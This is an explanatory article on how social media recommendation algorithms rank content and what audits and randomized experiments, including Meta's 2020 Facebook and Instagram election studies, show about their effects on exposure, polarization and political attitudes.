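# How Strongly Do Recommendation Algorithms Change What People Believe?

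## What does a recommendation algorithm do, and how would we know that it changed a belief?

A recommendation algorithm, or recommender, is software that selects and orders the posts or videos each user of a platform sees. Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube and TikTok all use one, and billions of people see the results. Many fear that these algorithms also shape what people think, especially about politics. To test this, researchers must distinguish what a platform shows people, which they call exposure, from what people come to believe. They can record exposure fairly easily, but changes in belief are much harder to detect and harder still to attribute to an algorithm.

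### How a platform builds a feed

X is the easiest platform to describe, because it publishes much of its code. In the description of its "For You" feed that X (2026) released in May, the software starts by gathering candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts from strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. It drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts. A neural network then takes the user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen different reactions. These include liking, replying, lingering on the post, blocking the author and reporting the post. A formula turns the probabilities into a single number:

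score = sum of (weight × predicted probability), over all the reactions

X gives positive weights to reactions it wants more of and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. The software then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, sorts the posts by score, and uses the top of the list as the feed.

Most platforms use some version of this weighted sum, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022). The usual name for this is "engagement ranking", but the feeds it produces are quite different because platforms count different reactions. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes Facebook's target as a mix of likes, reactions, comments and reshares, and YouTube's as expected watch time. YouTube ranked by clicks until 2012,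 and switched after misleading thumbnails became ubiquitous. The choice of target affects a feed's tone as well as its topics. According to Edelson's *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (2025), people tend to cut intense sessions short, so a platform that maximizes watch time has a reason to recommend calmer material.

An invented example shows how much a post's ranking depends on the weights. It scores three posts using the weights that X published in August 2026, as Social Media Today reported them: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability of that action, so one actual report does not take 234 points off a post. The last column swaps the weights on likes and replies.

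| Post | Like | Reply | Copy link | Report | Score, X's weights | Score, like and reply swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 1.010 |
| Angry political post | 5% | 8% | 0 | 0.05% | 0.308 | 0.173 |
| News article | 8% | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0.290 | 0.605 |

The political post, for instance, scores 0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.08 − 234 × 0.0005 = 0.308 under X's weights, which puts it first, with the article second and the photo last. Under the swapped weights the order reverses, even though the user and the predictions are the same. The negative weights can also change the order. If the predicted chance of a report rose from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500, the political post would drop to last under either set of weights.

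Something like this happened on X. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies. Bier called the reply prediction the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts written to provoke anger, and said X had since raised the weight for posts by friends. The weights keep changing, so the August figures above may no longer be current. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the public code from December 2026 by a user called Mick, put a like at 0.708.

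A published formula is not enough to show what a feed amplifies. In 2023, Twitter (now X) became the first major platform to release the weights in its ranking formula. Narayanan noted at the time, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, that the trained models and user data stayed private, and that a score's effect on a post's reach depends on a feedback loop between users and software. To learn what the feed does to people, outsiders have to observe it or experiment on it.

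### How politics gets into the model

A recommender can learn its users' politics even if its scoring formula contains nothing about left or right. *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* (Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti, 2026) shows step by step how this happens.

The researchers started with nearly 40,000 French Twitter users from 2019, all of whom followed politicians. They had already estimated each user's position on a left-right scale from 0 to 10, based on the accounts that user followed. They withheld these estimates from the recommender and instead gave it a table of how often each user had shared links to each website, drawn from about 23.5 million posts.

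The recommender they trained uses matrix factorization, a standard technique that gives every user and every website a list of numbers, all of the same length (here, twelve). To predict how much a user will like a site, the software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Training adjusts all the lists until these sums roughly reproduce the sharing table. The recommender worked well. On average, about 35% of a user's top ten recommendations were sites that the user had shared but that the researchers had held back from training, compared with about 0.01% for random guessing.

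They then examined what the twelve numbers represented. For each number, they measured how far users at a given political position were from the average user, in standard deviations (the standard deviation, or s.d., is the typical spread of values in a group), and averaged this distance across the left-right scale. The result was large for two of the numbers, at 0.94 and 0.59 s.d. The equivalent distance for age never exceeded 0.16 s.d. on any of the twelve, and for gender it never exceeded 0.14. The model used one number to track how far a user leaned left and another to track how far a user leaned right, rather than a single left-right axis. Left-wing news sites likewise stood out on the first of these numbers, and right-wing sites on the second.

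Faverjon and colleagues also shrank those two numbers step by step to zero. Accuracy fell only a little, by 0.02 for right-leaning users and 0.11 for the far left, and every group's recommendations moved towards the centre. The recommendations also became less varied, going from a mixture of partisan and mainstream outlets to mostly mainstream ones. This suggests that making a recommender blind to politics may not broaden people's reading.

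This small model was trained on unusually political people, and X's system is far more complex. But X's software also finds posts from strangers by multiplying a user's list of numbers by a post's, and it has much more behaviour to learn from, so it probably encodes politics too. The result only concerns how people's opinions influence the software, though.

The popular worry is the opposite, and the activist Eli Pariser named it in the 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. Pariser argued that personalization would show people more of what they had already clicked on, and that opposing views would disappear without anyone noticing. The argument is right only if feeds narrow what people see and that narrowing changes what they think. Showing that feeds are narrow is not evidence that they change beliefs.

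### What might change, and how to measure it

"What people think" can mean several things. If a user's feed fills up for three months with posts about illegal border crossings, they might come to overestimate the number of crossings (a factual belief), support a stricter border law (a policy view), or rank immigration above health care (an issue priority). They might also start to identify as a Republican, grow colder towards Democrats, or change their behaviour by voting, donating or spending more time on the app. Any of these can change without the others, so someone can learn a lot from a feed and still vote as before.

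American researchers focus most on people's feelings about the other party, a topic they call affective polarization. They usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey question in which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees, and a larger gap means more polarization.

Other outcomes are measured on other scales, so researchers convert effects into standard deviations (s.d.) to compare them. If thermometer gaps in a population have an s.d. of 30 degrees, a change of 3 degrees is 0.1 s.d. On a bell-shaped distribution, that would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. Effects in this field are often smaller. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that alternative rankings cut an index of affective polarization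 by about 0.03 s.d., including a drop of about 1.5 degrees in the thermometer gap. They also report that the American gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so a 1.5-degree drop would undo two and a half years of growth.

Random assignment lets an experimenter attribute a difference like this to the feed. If a coin toss decides who gets the new feed, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. But people do not always keep the feed they were assigned. Suppose 1,000 people receive a new feed and 400 of them switch back on the first day. The thermometer gap falls by 2 degrees among the 600 who stay and does not change among the rest. The average over everyone assigned to the new feed is a fall of 1.2 degrees, and the difference between that average and the control group's is the intention-to-treat effect. The 400 are included because people who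 keep a new feed probably differ from people who abandon it, and comparing only the stayers with the control group would mix that difference into the result. Including them means that the intention-to-treat effect understates what the feed does to those who use it.

### What a null result rules out

Every estimate has a margin of error. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of a study, 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect. When the range includes zero, researchers report a null result, which often becomes "no effect" in headlines. Whether that wording is fair depends on how wide the range is.

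Suppose an experiment assigns 1,000 people to a new feed and 1,000 to the old one, and the thermometer gap again has an s.d. of 30 degrees. The margin of error is about 1.96 × 30 × √(2/1,000), or 2.6 degrees. If the new feed lowers the gap by 0.5 degrees on average, the interval runs from a fall of 3.1 degrees to a rise of 2.1. By the usual standard, this rules out a fall of 5 degrees but not a fall of 1.5 degrees, the size of effect that Stray and colleagues reported. With 10,000 people in each group and the same estimate, the margin shrinks to about 0.8 degrees and the interval runs from a fall of 1.3 to a rise of 0.3, which rules out a 1.5-degree fall too. Both experiments would count as null results, but only the larger one is precise enough to tell us much about effects of the size that feeds seem to produce.

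Even a precise null result applies only to the outcome, people and period studied. If an experiment finds no change in party feeling over three months, we still don't know what happens to factual beliefs, or what happens over ten years.

Researchers who measure many outcomes can find apparent effects by luck. With ten unrelated outcomes and no true effect on any of them, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% significance test is about 40%. Careful teams therefore preregister their studies, committing in writing to their outcomes and analysis before they see the data. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten primary outcomes and found significant changes in three.

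### Compared with what?

An algorithm has an effect only relative to some alternative, and studies use three.

Some studies compare a ranked feed with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. This is the natural test of whether platforms' current ranking changes people, but switching feeds alters many things at once. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. The users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their attitudes did not change significantly over three months. That result reflects the combined effect of everything the switch changed, and some of those changes could have offset each other. A chronological feed is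 also not a neutral baseline, because it favours whoever posts most often.

Other studies compare the platform's default ranking with an altered ranking, such as one that moves hostile posts down. The experimenter can change one feature and hold most others constant, which makes a positive result easier to interpret. These studies test whether a different ranking could shift attitudes, but they do not measure how far the existing ranking has already shifted them, because the altered feed may be unlike anything people would see without an algorithm.

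The third comparison is between using the platform and not using it. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stay away for some weeks. That removes the algorithm along with friends' posts, advertisements and the hours spent scrolling, and it adds whatever people do instead, such as watching television news. A change in someone's views may therefore have little to do with the ranking, and the ranking could still matter even if views don't change, if something else about the platform offsets its effect.

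## Do algorithms steer people towards one-sided or extreme content?

Pariser's argument starts with what people see, so we first need to know whether ranking shows them a more partisan, hostile or extreme selection than they would otherwise get. Researchers study this with audits, which use automated accounts or copies of real users' feeds to record what a recommender shows. The main audits rely on data from 2016 to 2024, and platforms have changed their software since, so the results describe feeds at the time the data was collected.

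### Does ranking favour one political side?

The largest audit came from Twitter itself. When the company introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on a chronological feed, including nearly two million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed, and calculated how much ranking increased the reach of a set of tweets. An amplification of 0% means the tweets reached the same share of both groups, and 200% means they reached three times as large a share of the ranked group.

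"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" examined tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Twitter's ranking algorithm boosted the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one in every country except Germany, where there was no significant difference. The gap was widest in Canada, where the boost was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less of a boost than moderate parties in the same country, which counts against the idea that ranking favours extremes. The rightward tilt was weaker for links to American news outlets, and it varied with the rating service used to classify the outlets' politics.

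Although the party totals favored the right, Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between party and amplification when they looked at politicians individually. Both results can be true because audiences overlap. Suppose two parties each have two legislators, and each legislator reaches 100 different users on a chronological feed. Ranking then gives every legislator 50 more readers. If one party's legislators both gain the same 50 people, the party's total audience grows from 200 to 250, or 25%. If the other party's legislators gain different people, its audience grows to 300, or 50%. The right's advantage may therefore have come from less overlap among its legislators' extra readers, rather than from a higher score for right-wing tweets. The study's figures probably also understate the effect of ranking, since people on the chronological feed still saw posts that users of the ranked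 feed had shared.

TikTok is different because its "For You" feed depends very little on whom a user follows. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) audited the feed with bots in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Each week for about six months before the election, they set up 21 new accounts on separate phones, with locations faked to New York, Texas or Georgia. Most bots spent a day watching up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. The 323 successful runs produced about 284,000 recommendations. Roughly one in four had a transcript, and the researchers used language models to classify the politics of those.

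Republican bot accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic ones did. Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, mostly because they were shown more attacks on their own party. They got anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, while Republican accounts got anti-Republican ones at 5.8%. Videos that praised the other party were about equally rare for both. Political recommendations jumped after the first day and then declined over the rest of the week, but stayed above the level that apolitical accounts saw.

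Ibrahim and colleagues found that differences in likes, comments, plays and follower counts could not account for the imbalance. That doesn't mean TikTok favoured Republicans on purpose. Eight of the twelve Democratic channels used to train the bots belonged to officeholders, while the Republican set was weighted towards independent creators. A recommender that learns from shared viewing habits might well group fans of officeholders separately from fans of independent commentators, whatever their party. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an earlier audit with 360 bots, reported a tilt in the other direction. Ranking by engagement does not seem to favour one side by nature, and the lean probably depends on the platform, the moment and what people are posting.

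### Does ranking favour hostile posts?

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each person and the ten newest from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

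The ranked tweets were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 s.d., and the gap rose to 0.75 s.d. among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opposing party, both by 0.24 s.d. These figures are based on the spread of ratings in the chronological feed, so they can't be compared with a 0.24 s.d. change in someone's political attitudes. Participants said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about the other party, by 0.17 s.d., but they were reporting their feelings right after reading each tweet. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in how people felt about the parties after three months on a different feed. Both findings could be right if the irritation fades or if people already get plenty of it elsewhere.

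Milli and colleagues also asked whether people wanted to see this material. Overall, participants wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 s.d.), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18 s.d.). For politics, at least, the algorithm was predicting what people would react to, which differed from what they said they wanted.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked for the same mismatch in people's broader values. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X installed an extension that recorded their feeds. They also reported how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition, security and caring for others. A language model rated how strongly each post expressed each value. For posts from accounts a user followed, the researchers compared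 the values the algorithm promoted with the values the user held. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (exactly the opposite order) to 1 (the same order).

People tended to follow accounts that shared their values (a correlation of 0.30), but the algorithm had a weak tendency to promote values that differed from their own (−0.15). This tendency appeared mostly among Democrats, at −0.23. For Republicans the correlation was −0.04, and in a replication it was slightly positive. The algorithm promoted posts about tradition, rules and security and demoted posts about caring for others, so the pattern may partly reflect the rightward lean that Huszár and colleagues measured. Epstein and colleagues note that a 2026 experiment on X also found a boost for conservative content.

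Epstein and colleagues suggest that this happens because people argue with posts. Users' likes and reposts matched their values, but Democrats' replies did not, presumably because people often reply to posts that annoy them. Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so someone who argued with a post could expect to see more posts like it. The evidence for this explanation is thin. The personal engagement records cover 961 events from 149 people, and only 6.8% of those events, or about 65, were replies. Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. The weights that X published in August 2026 gave a reply ten times the weight of a like, so any such feedback loop may be weaker now.

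### Do feeds seal people off from the other side?

In 2024, X promoted posts to Democrats that clashed with their values, and TikTok showed them attacks on their own party. This was closer to the opposite of Pariser's prediction that opposing views would drop out of people's feeds.

Other evidence fits the prediction better. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that ranking boosted tweets from far-left friends by about 22% for far-left participants, though with only 51 such people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 43%. Users may also want to see less from the other side than they do now. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the other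 side stayed about as common as before.

The broadest measurements come from González-Bailón and colleagues (2023), who worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to study political news links and 208 million American adults on Facebook around the 2020 election. Iyer (2023) summarizes the results in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The researchers used a segregation index, which compares the audiences of the news sites that conservatives and liberals see. It runs from 0 for fully shared audiences to 1 for complete separation, and they found a value of roughly 0.35. The index would be 0.35 if, for example, the sites a typical conservative sees had a 65% conservative audience and those a typical liberal sees had a 30% conservative audience.

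Audiences were more segregated for the news that appeared in people's feeds than for the news they could have seen, and more segregated still for the news they clicked on or shared. Either the algorithm or people's own choices could produce this pattern, and their effects cannot be fully separated with these data. News from Pages and Groups had more segregated audiences than news from friends, which suggests that users' choices about what to join matter a good deal. Political news links were only 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook, although most of their feed came from politically like-minded sources.

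### Does YouTube lead viewers step by step to extremism?

The best-known fear about algorithms recommending extreme content concerns YouTube. In a 2018 *New York Times* essay, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that the site kept recommending more extreme versions of whatever people watched, and that it might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) looked for this pipeline in more than 72 million comments on videos from 349 channels. It sorted the political channels of interest into three communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" was made up of academics and podcasters who discussed subjects such as race and IQ. The "alt-lite" entertained white supremacist ideas but rejected the label, and the "alt-right" promoted such ideas openly. People who had at first commented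 only on the milder channels consistently went on to comment on alt-right ones, and they made up a significant share of the alt-right's commenters.

Comments show where people went but not whether recommendations led them there, so the team also collected more than two million recommendations in mid-2019. Alt-lite channels were easy to reach from Intellectual Dark Web channels. Alt-right videos were reachable only through YouTube's channel recommendations, not its video recommendations. These recommendations were not personalized, so they may differ from what a committed viewer would have seen.

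The fact that recommendations can lead to extreme content also doesn't mean that many people follow them there. *Systematic review*, a survey of YouTube audits, reports that one crawler got from videos about martial arts and tiny houses to conspiracy theories.

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), by Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, tracked the browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. News made up 11% of YouTube consumption, and most of it came from mainstream sources. The far-right audience was small and shrank slightly over the four years, though its total watch time rose slightly. Its members also consumed far-right material elsewhere online, which suggests that they came to YouTube already wanting it.

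Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view by combining a national sample with browser plug-ins. They found that few people watched extreme channels, and that those who did tended to subscribe to them and to score higher on hostile sexism, according to Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. This doesn't show how these viewers first came across the channels, and they might have subscribed after a recommendation.

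### Separating the viewer from the algorithm

Viewing records show what people watched, but not what they would have watched if they had simply followed YouTube's suggestions. Ordinary bots have the opposite problem, because they show where the suggestions lead but not where a real person would have gone. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two:

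1. They took a sequence of 120 videos that a real person had watched.
2. Four bots, each logged in to its own account, watched the first 60. YouTube then had the same viewing history for all four.
3. One bot carried on with the person's remaining 60 videos. The others switched to fixed rules: click the top video in the sidebar, click a random sidebar video, or click a random homepage video.
4. The researchers scored each video by the politics of its channel and subtracted the rule-following bot's average from the imitating bot's.

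Suppose a score of 0 is neutral and anything above 0.16 counts as far right. The person's remaining videos average 0.20, and the bot that clicks the top suggestion averages 0.10. An ordinary audit would show that YouTube recommended right-leaning videos. But the person's viewing was 0.10 further right than the bot's, so following the suggestions would have made it more moderate. If the bot had averaged 0.25 instead, following the suggestions would have moved the person's viewing further right.

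The experiment used 125 viewing histories, most of them from heavy viewers of far-right videos, who are rare in the population. Under all three rules, the bots ended up, on average, with less partisan videos than the real people did. The difference was small for centrists and large for the heaviest far-right viewers. A separate test on far-left viewers gave similar results. The videos did not become steadily more extreme as the bots kept clicking.

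In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist's viewing. The sidebar stopped recommending far-right videos after about 30 videos. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right suggestions after 90 videos, especially to bots with a longer far-right history.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the algorithm leads passive viewers to extreme content. But real viewers do not click by rule, and a far-right viewer may pick the one extreme video that a list can contain even when it is moderate on average. YouTube was also already making recommendations when the real people built up their viewing histories, so what is counted as preference may include tastes that earlier recommendations helped to form.

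YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and said that this cut watch time for borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. The bots ran in 2023, after this change, so Tufekci could have been right about 2018, but nobody can rebuild the old system to check.

### Do slanted recommendations change opinions?

Liu and colleagues measured attitudes. They built a site that resembled YouTube, filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments between 2021 and 2024. In the first three, participants watched an opening video and then chose each following video from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. For a random half of participants, two of the four recommendations agreed with the video they had just watched and two opposed it. For the rest, three agreed and one opposed it. Liberals and conservatives began with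 a video from their own side, and moderates were randomly assigned a video from one side or the other.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. Among liberals, those who got slanted recommendations chose a share of liberal videos 6 percentage points higher than those who got balanced ones. Among conservatives, that share was 12 points lower. The researchers compared policy views in four groups in each of the three experiments, and only two of the twelve comparisons showed a significant effect. Both were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video more conservative by 0.05. Neither effect appeared in the second experiment, which covered the same topic. Trust in the media and feelings about the parties showed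 no consistent change.

These null results are fairly informative because the experiments could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04. The videos themselves also had some influence. Among moderates given slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. However, the two sets of recommendations differed by only one video in four, so the experiments tested only a mild filter bubble.

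The fourth experiment was a stronger test of the rabbit-hole hypothesis. It assigned 1,032 people to fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalation had no detectable effect on their views.

The main limitation is the short timescale. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, which is far longer than in most experiments of this kind but very little compared with years of daily viewing. Most answered the final survey immediately afterwards, so the results don't measure slow changes. The samples were also too small to detect a strong effect confined to a small, susceptible group, which is the kind of effect that matters most for violent extremism.

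## What did the Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020 find?

The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study changed people's real feeds for three months, unlike the brief video experiments by Liu and colleagues. Meta, which owns both platforms, ran it with academics led by Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker. One experiment put posts in chronological order, another removed reshared posts, and a third demoted posts from politically like-minded sources. All three changed what people saw, but none detectably changed their political attitudes.

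The platforms recruited volunteers by placing survey invitations at the top of American users' feeds in August and September 2020. The researchers then randomly assigned the volunteers to feeds, kept the new feeds running from 24 September to 23 December, and invited everyone to complete five surveys. The volunteers were unusually heavy users. Those in the control group, who kept the normal feed, spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American monthly user, as Iyer reports. To correct for such differences, the researchers weighted the answers so that the sample better resembled the platforms' users as a whole.

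### A chronological feed

Guess and colleagues' experiments with a chronological feed included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, counting the control groups (Princeton SPIA, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023). Eckles's *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (2023) reports that the chronological feed cut users' time on Facebook by 21%. Iyer says it fell by 73%, but he seems to have misread a figure for how heavily the control group used Facebook.

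The chronological feed also changed what people saw. In the control group, about 14% of what people saw on Facebook was political, and less than 3% came from untrustworthy sources, meaning those that Meta's fact-checking partners had repeatedly flagged. The chronological feed raised the political share, raised the untrustworthy share by more than two-thirds, and cut uncivil content by almost half. Facebook's ranking therefore seemed to show people less from untrustworthy sources but more uncivil content, although critics later questioned the conclusion about untrustworthy sources.

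Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarization or in issue polarization, which is the distance between partisans' views on policy. The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.032 s.d. on affective polarization on either platform. The economist Cunningham (2023) puts the 95% margin of error for that outcome at about 0.03 s.d. in all three feed experiments. If thermometer gaps have an s.d. of 30 degrees, that margin is 0.9 degrees, or about a year and a half of average growth in the American gap.

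That margin is tight for social science, but it is about the size of the effect that Stray and colleagues later found when they tested alternative rankings. A similar effect could have gone undetected in the 2020 experiments.

Knowledge of recent news may have been an exception. Eckles reports that it fell by 0.035 standard deviations among participants on the chronological feed (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.061). That estimate is unweighted, and the drop was not statistically significant once the researchers weighted the sample to represent all users.

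### A feed without reshares

A reshare passes someone else's post on to a new audience, and resharing is the main way posts go viral. According to R Street's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?*, reshares made up about a quarter of the posts people saw on Facebook. In an experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, described in *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed all reshares from some participants' feeds.

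People whose feeds had no reshares spent about 5% less time on Facebook than the control group (64% more than the average user, compared with 73% more). Posts from groups largely replaced the reshares, and friends' posts fell by 10 percentage points as a share of the feed. People without reshares also saw much less political news, and the share of content from untrustworthy sources fell by nearly a third.

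This didn't reduce polarization, although Guess and colleagues had expected it to. Eckles gives a 95% interval for the change in affective polarization that runs from a fall of 0.005 s.d. to a rise of 0.030 s.d. (again unweighted). Any reduction over this period was therefore tiny, at least among the participants. The researchers also found no significant change in trust in the media, belief in the election's legitimacy or support for political violence.

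News knowledge did fall, by 0.07 s.d. among participants. The survey asked people to identify events from the past week, and those who saw no reshares did worse. Andrew Guess, a lead author, said in an interview with Grossmann (2023), *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, that most of the political news in people's Facebook feeds arrived through reshares. More of that news came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, he explained, so removing reshares removed more good information than bad. Guess and colleagues are less sure that the result would hold for all users, since the weighted estimate was not statistically significant.

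The surveys were sensitive enough to pick up a small change in what people knew, so the lack of any change in how they felt about the parties is probably not just due to poor measurement.

### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

The third experiment was the most direct test of the idea that people become polarized by hearing only from their own side. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) first measured how common this was. Meta's software already predicted each American user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). The researchers gave each Page and group the average score of its audience. They counted friends, Pages and groups at 0.4 or below as liberal and those at 0.6 or above as conservative. They called sources on the user's own side "like-minded" and those on the other side "cross-cutting".

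The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. About one user in five got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. Most of this content had nothing to do with politics, though, and only 6.9% of what the median user saw was political. A conservative friend's wedding photos, for example, count as like-minded content for a conservative user.

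Nyhan and colleagues assigned 23,377 users to either their usual feed or one that demoted everything from like-minded sources, including nonpolitical posts such as wedding photos. They made the demotion as strong as they could without leaving some people's feeds almost empty. They did not tell participants which feed they had.

This changed the political make-up of people's feeds far more than the other two experiments did:

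| Facebook feed | Content from like-minded sources | Content from cross-cutting sources |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% |

The control figures are the same in all three experiments, which suggests that the experiments shared a control group. If so, the three null results are not fully independent, because any quirk of that group would affect all three.

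On a typical day, people with the altered feed saw 92 posts from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the control group. Less than half of the lost share went to cross-cutting sources, and the rest went to sources that leaned neither way. People also saw less content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation and slightly less content that was uncivil. Their time on Facebook did not change significantly, which makes this a cleaner test than the chronological feed experiment, in which people also used the platform less.

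Users partly counteracted the change. They were more likely than people in the control group to engage with the like-minded posts they saw, and less likely to engage with the cross-cutting ones.

Nyhan and colleagues preregistered eight measures of attitudes. These covered affective polarization, how extreme people's ideology was, how consistently their views and votes followed it, and whether they held beliefs about the election that suited their party. The researchers took the measurements in November and December, after people had used the new feed for six to thirteen weeks, and found no significant change in any of the eight.

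Seven of the eight estimates were within about 0.03 s.d. of zero. The eighth was a 0.056 s.d. increase in how closely people's votes and opinions of candidates matched their ideology, the opposite of what an echo-chamber theory would predict. It was not significant after the researchers adjusted for testing several outcomes.

Nyhan and colleagues say they can rule out effects of 0.12 s.d. or more on all eight measures. That limit is fairly loose because it has to cover the least precise measure. For affective polarization, they calculate that the experiment could have detected an effect of 0.019 s.d. among participants. They also checked whether some people responded differently, such as those with more extreme views or more like-minded feeds. None of the 272 subgroup estimates was significant after adjustment.

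### Why didn't attitudes change?

One explanation is that the feeds contained little politics to begin with, so the like-minded experiment could remove only a few posts. If 14% of the control group's 267 daily posts were political, that is roughly 37 posts. Nyhan and colleagues found that the median Facebook user got 55% of their political content from like-minded sources, which would be about 20 of the 37. Cutting those 20 by a little over a third would remove about seven posts a day, and other political posts replaced some of them. People also kept watching television and talking to friends. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, from the same project, found that removing political advertisements for six weeks also had no detectable effect on polarization or turnout.

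The timing may also matter. Persuasion is usually hard, and most people had probably made up their minds by the last weeks of a bitter presidential campaign. The same change to the feed might have had a larger effect in a quieter period, or on an issue that people knew less about.

If these explanations are right, Facebook's ranking had little influence on most people's politics that autumn. Other explanations suggest that it could have had a large influence that the experiments were unable to detect. Many participants had already used Facebook for a decade or more, and views formed over that time may not fade in three months. Nyhan and colleagues found some evidence against this, since people who had joined recently responded no differently from long-standing users, but they still call for longer experiments and for studies of new users.

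Participants' friends were also still using ranked feeds. Suppose Facebook's algorithm promotes angry posts, so people write more of them. Someone who switches to a chronological feed will still see those posts, because their friends are still writing for an audience that the algorithm selects. An experiment that changes feeds only for scattered individuals can't measure this effect.

For ethical reasons, the researchers reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it. Increasing it might polarize people even if reducing it doesn't make them less polarized. The chronological feed also changed many things at once, and their effects may have offset one another.

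Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media on polarization could be 10 or 20 times what these experiments would measure, after allowing for their short duration, the limited change in exposure, the influence of friends and other factors. The experiments could easily have missed an effect of 0.03 s.d., which would then imply a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6 s.d. American affective polarization grew by about 1.1 s.d. over forty years, so that would be a substantial part of the increase.

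The multiplier is very rough, and Cunningham doesn't think social media is the main cause of American polarization. That polarization began rising about twenty years before social media existed, and from 1996 to 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to be online. Polarization also hasn't risen consistently in other countries that adopted the same platforms. The case against a large effect therefore rests at least as much on these trends as on the experiments.

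### Did Meta's emergency changes distort the results?

Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break glass" changes to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud and other inflammatory content, so the control group may not have shown the effects of Facebook's normal ranking. The original paper on the chronological feed did not report these changes.

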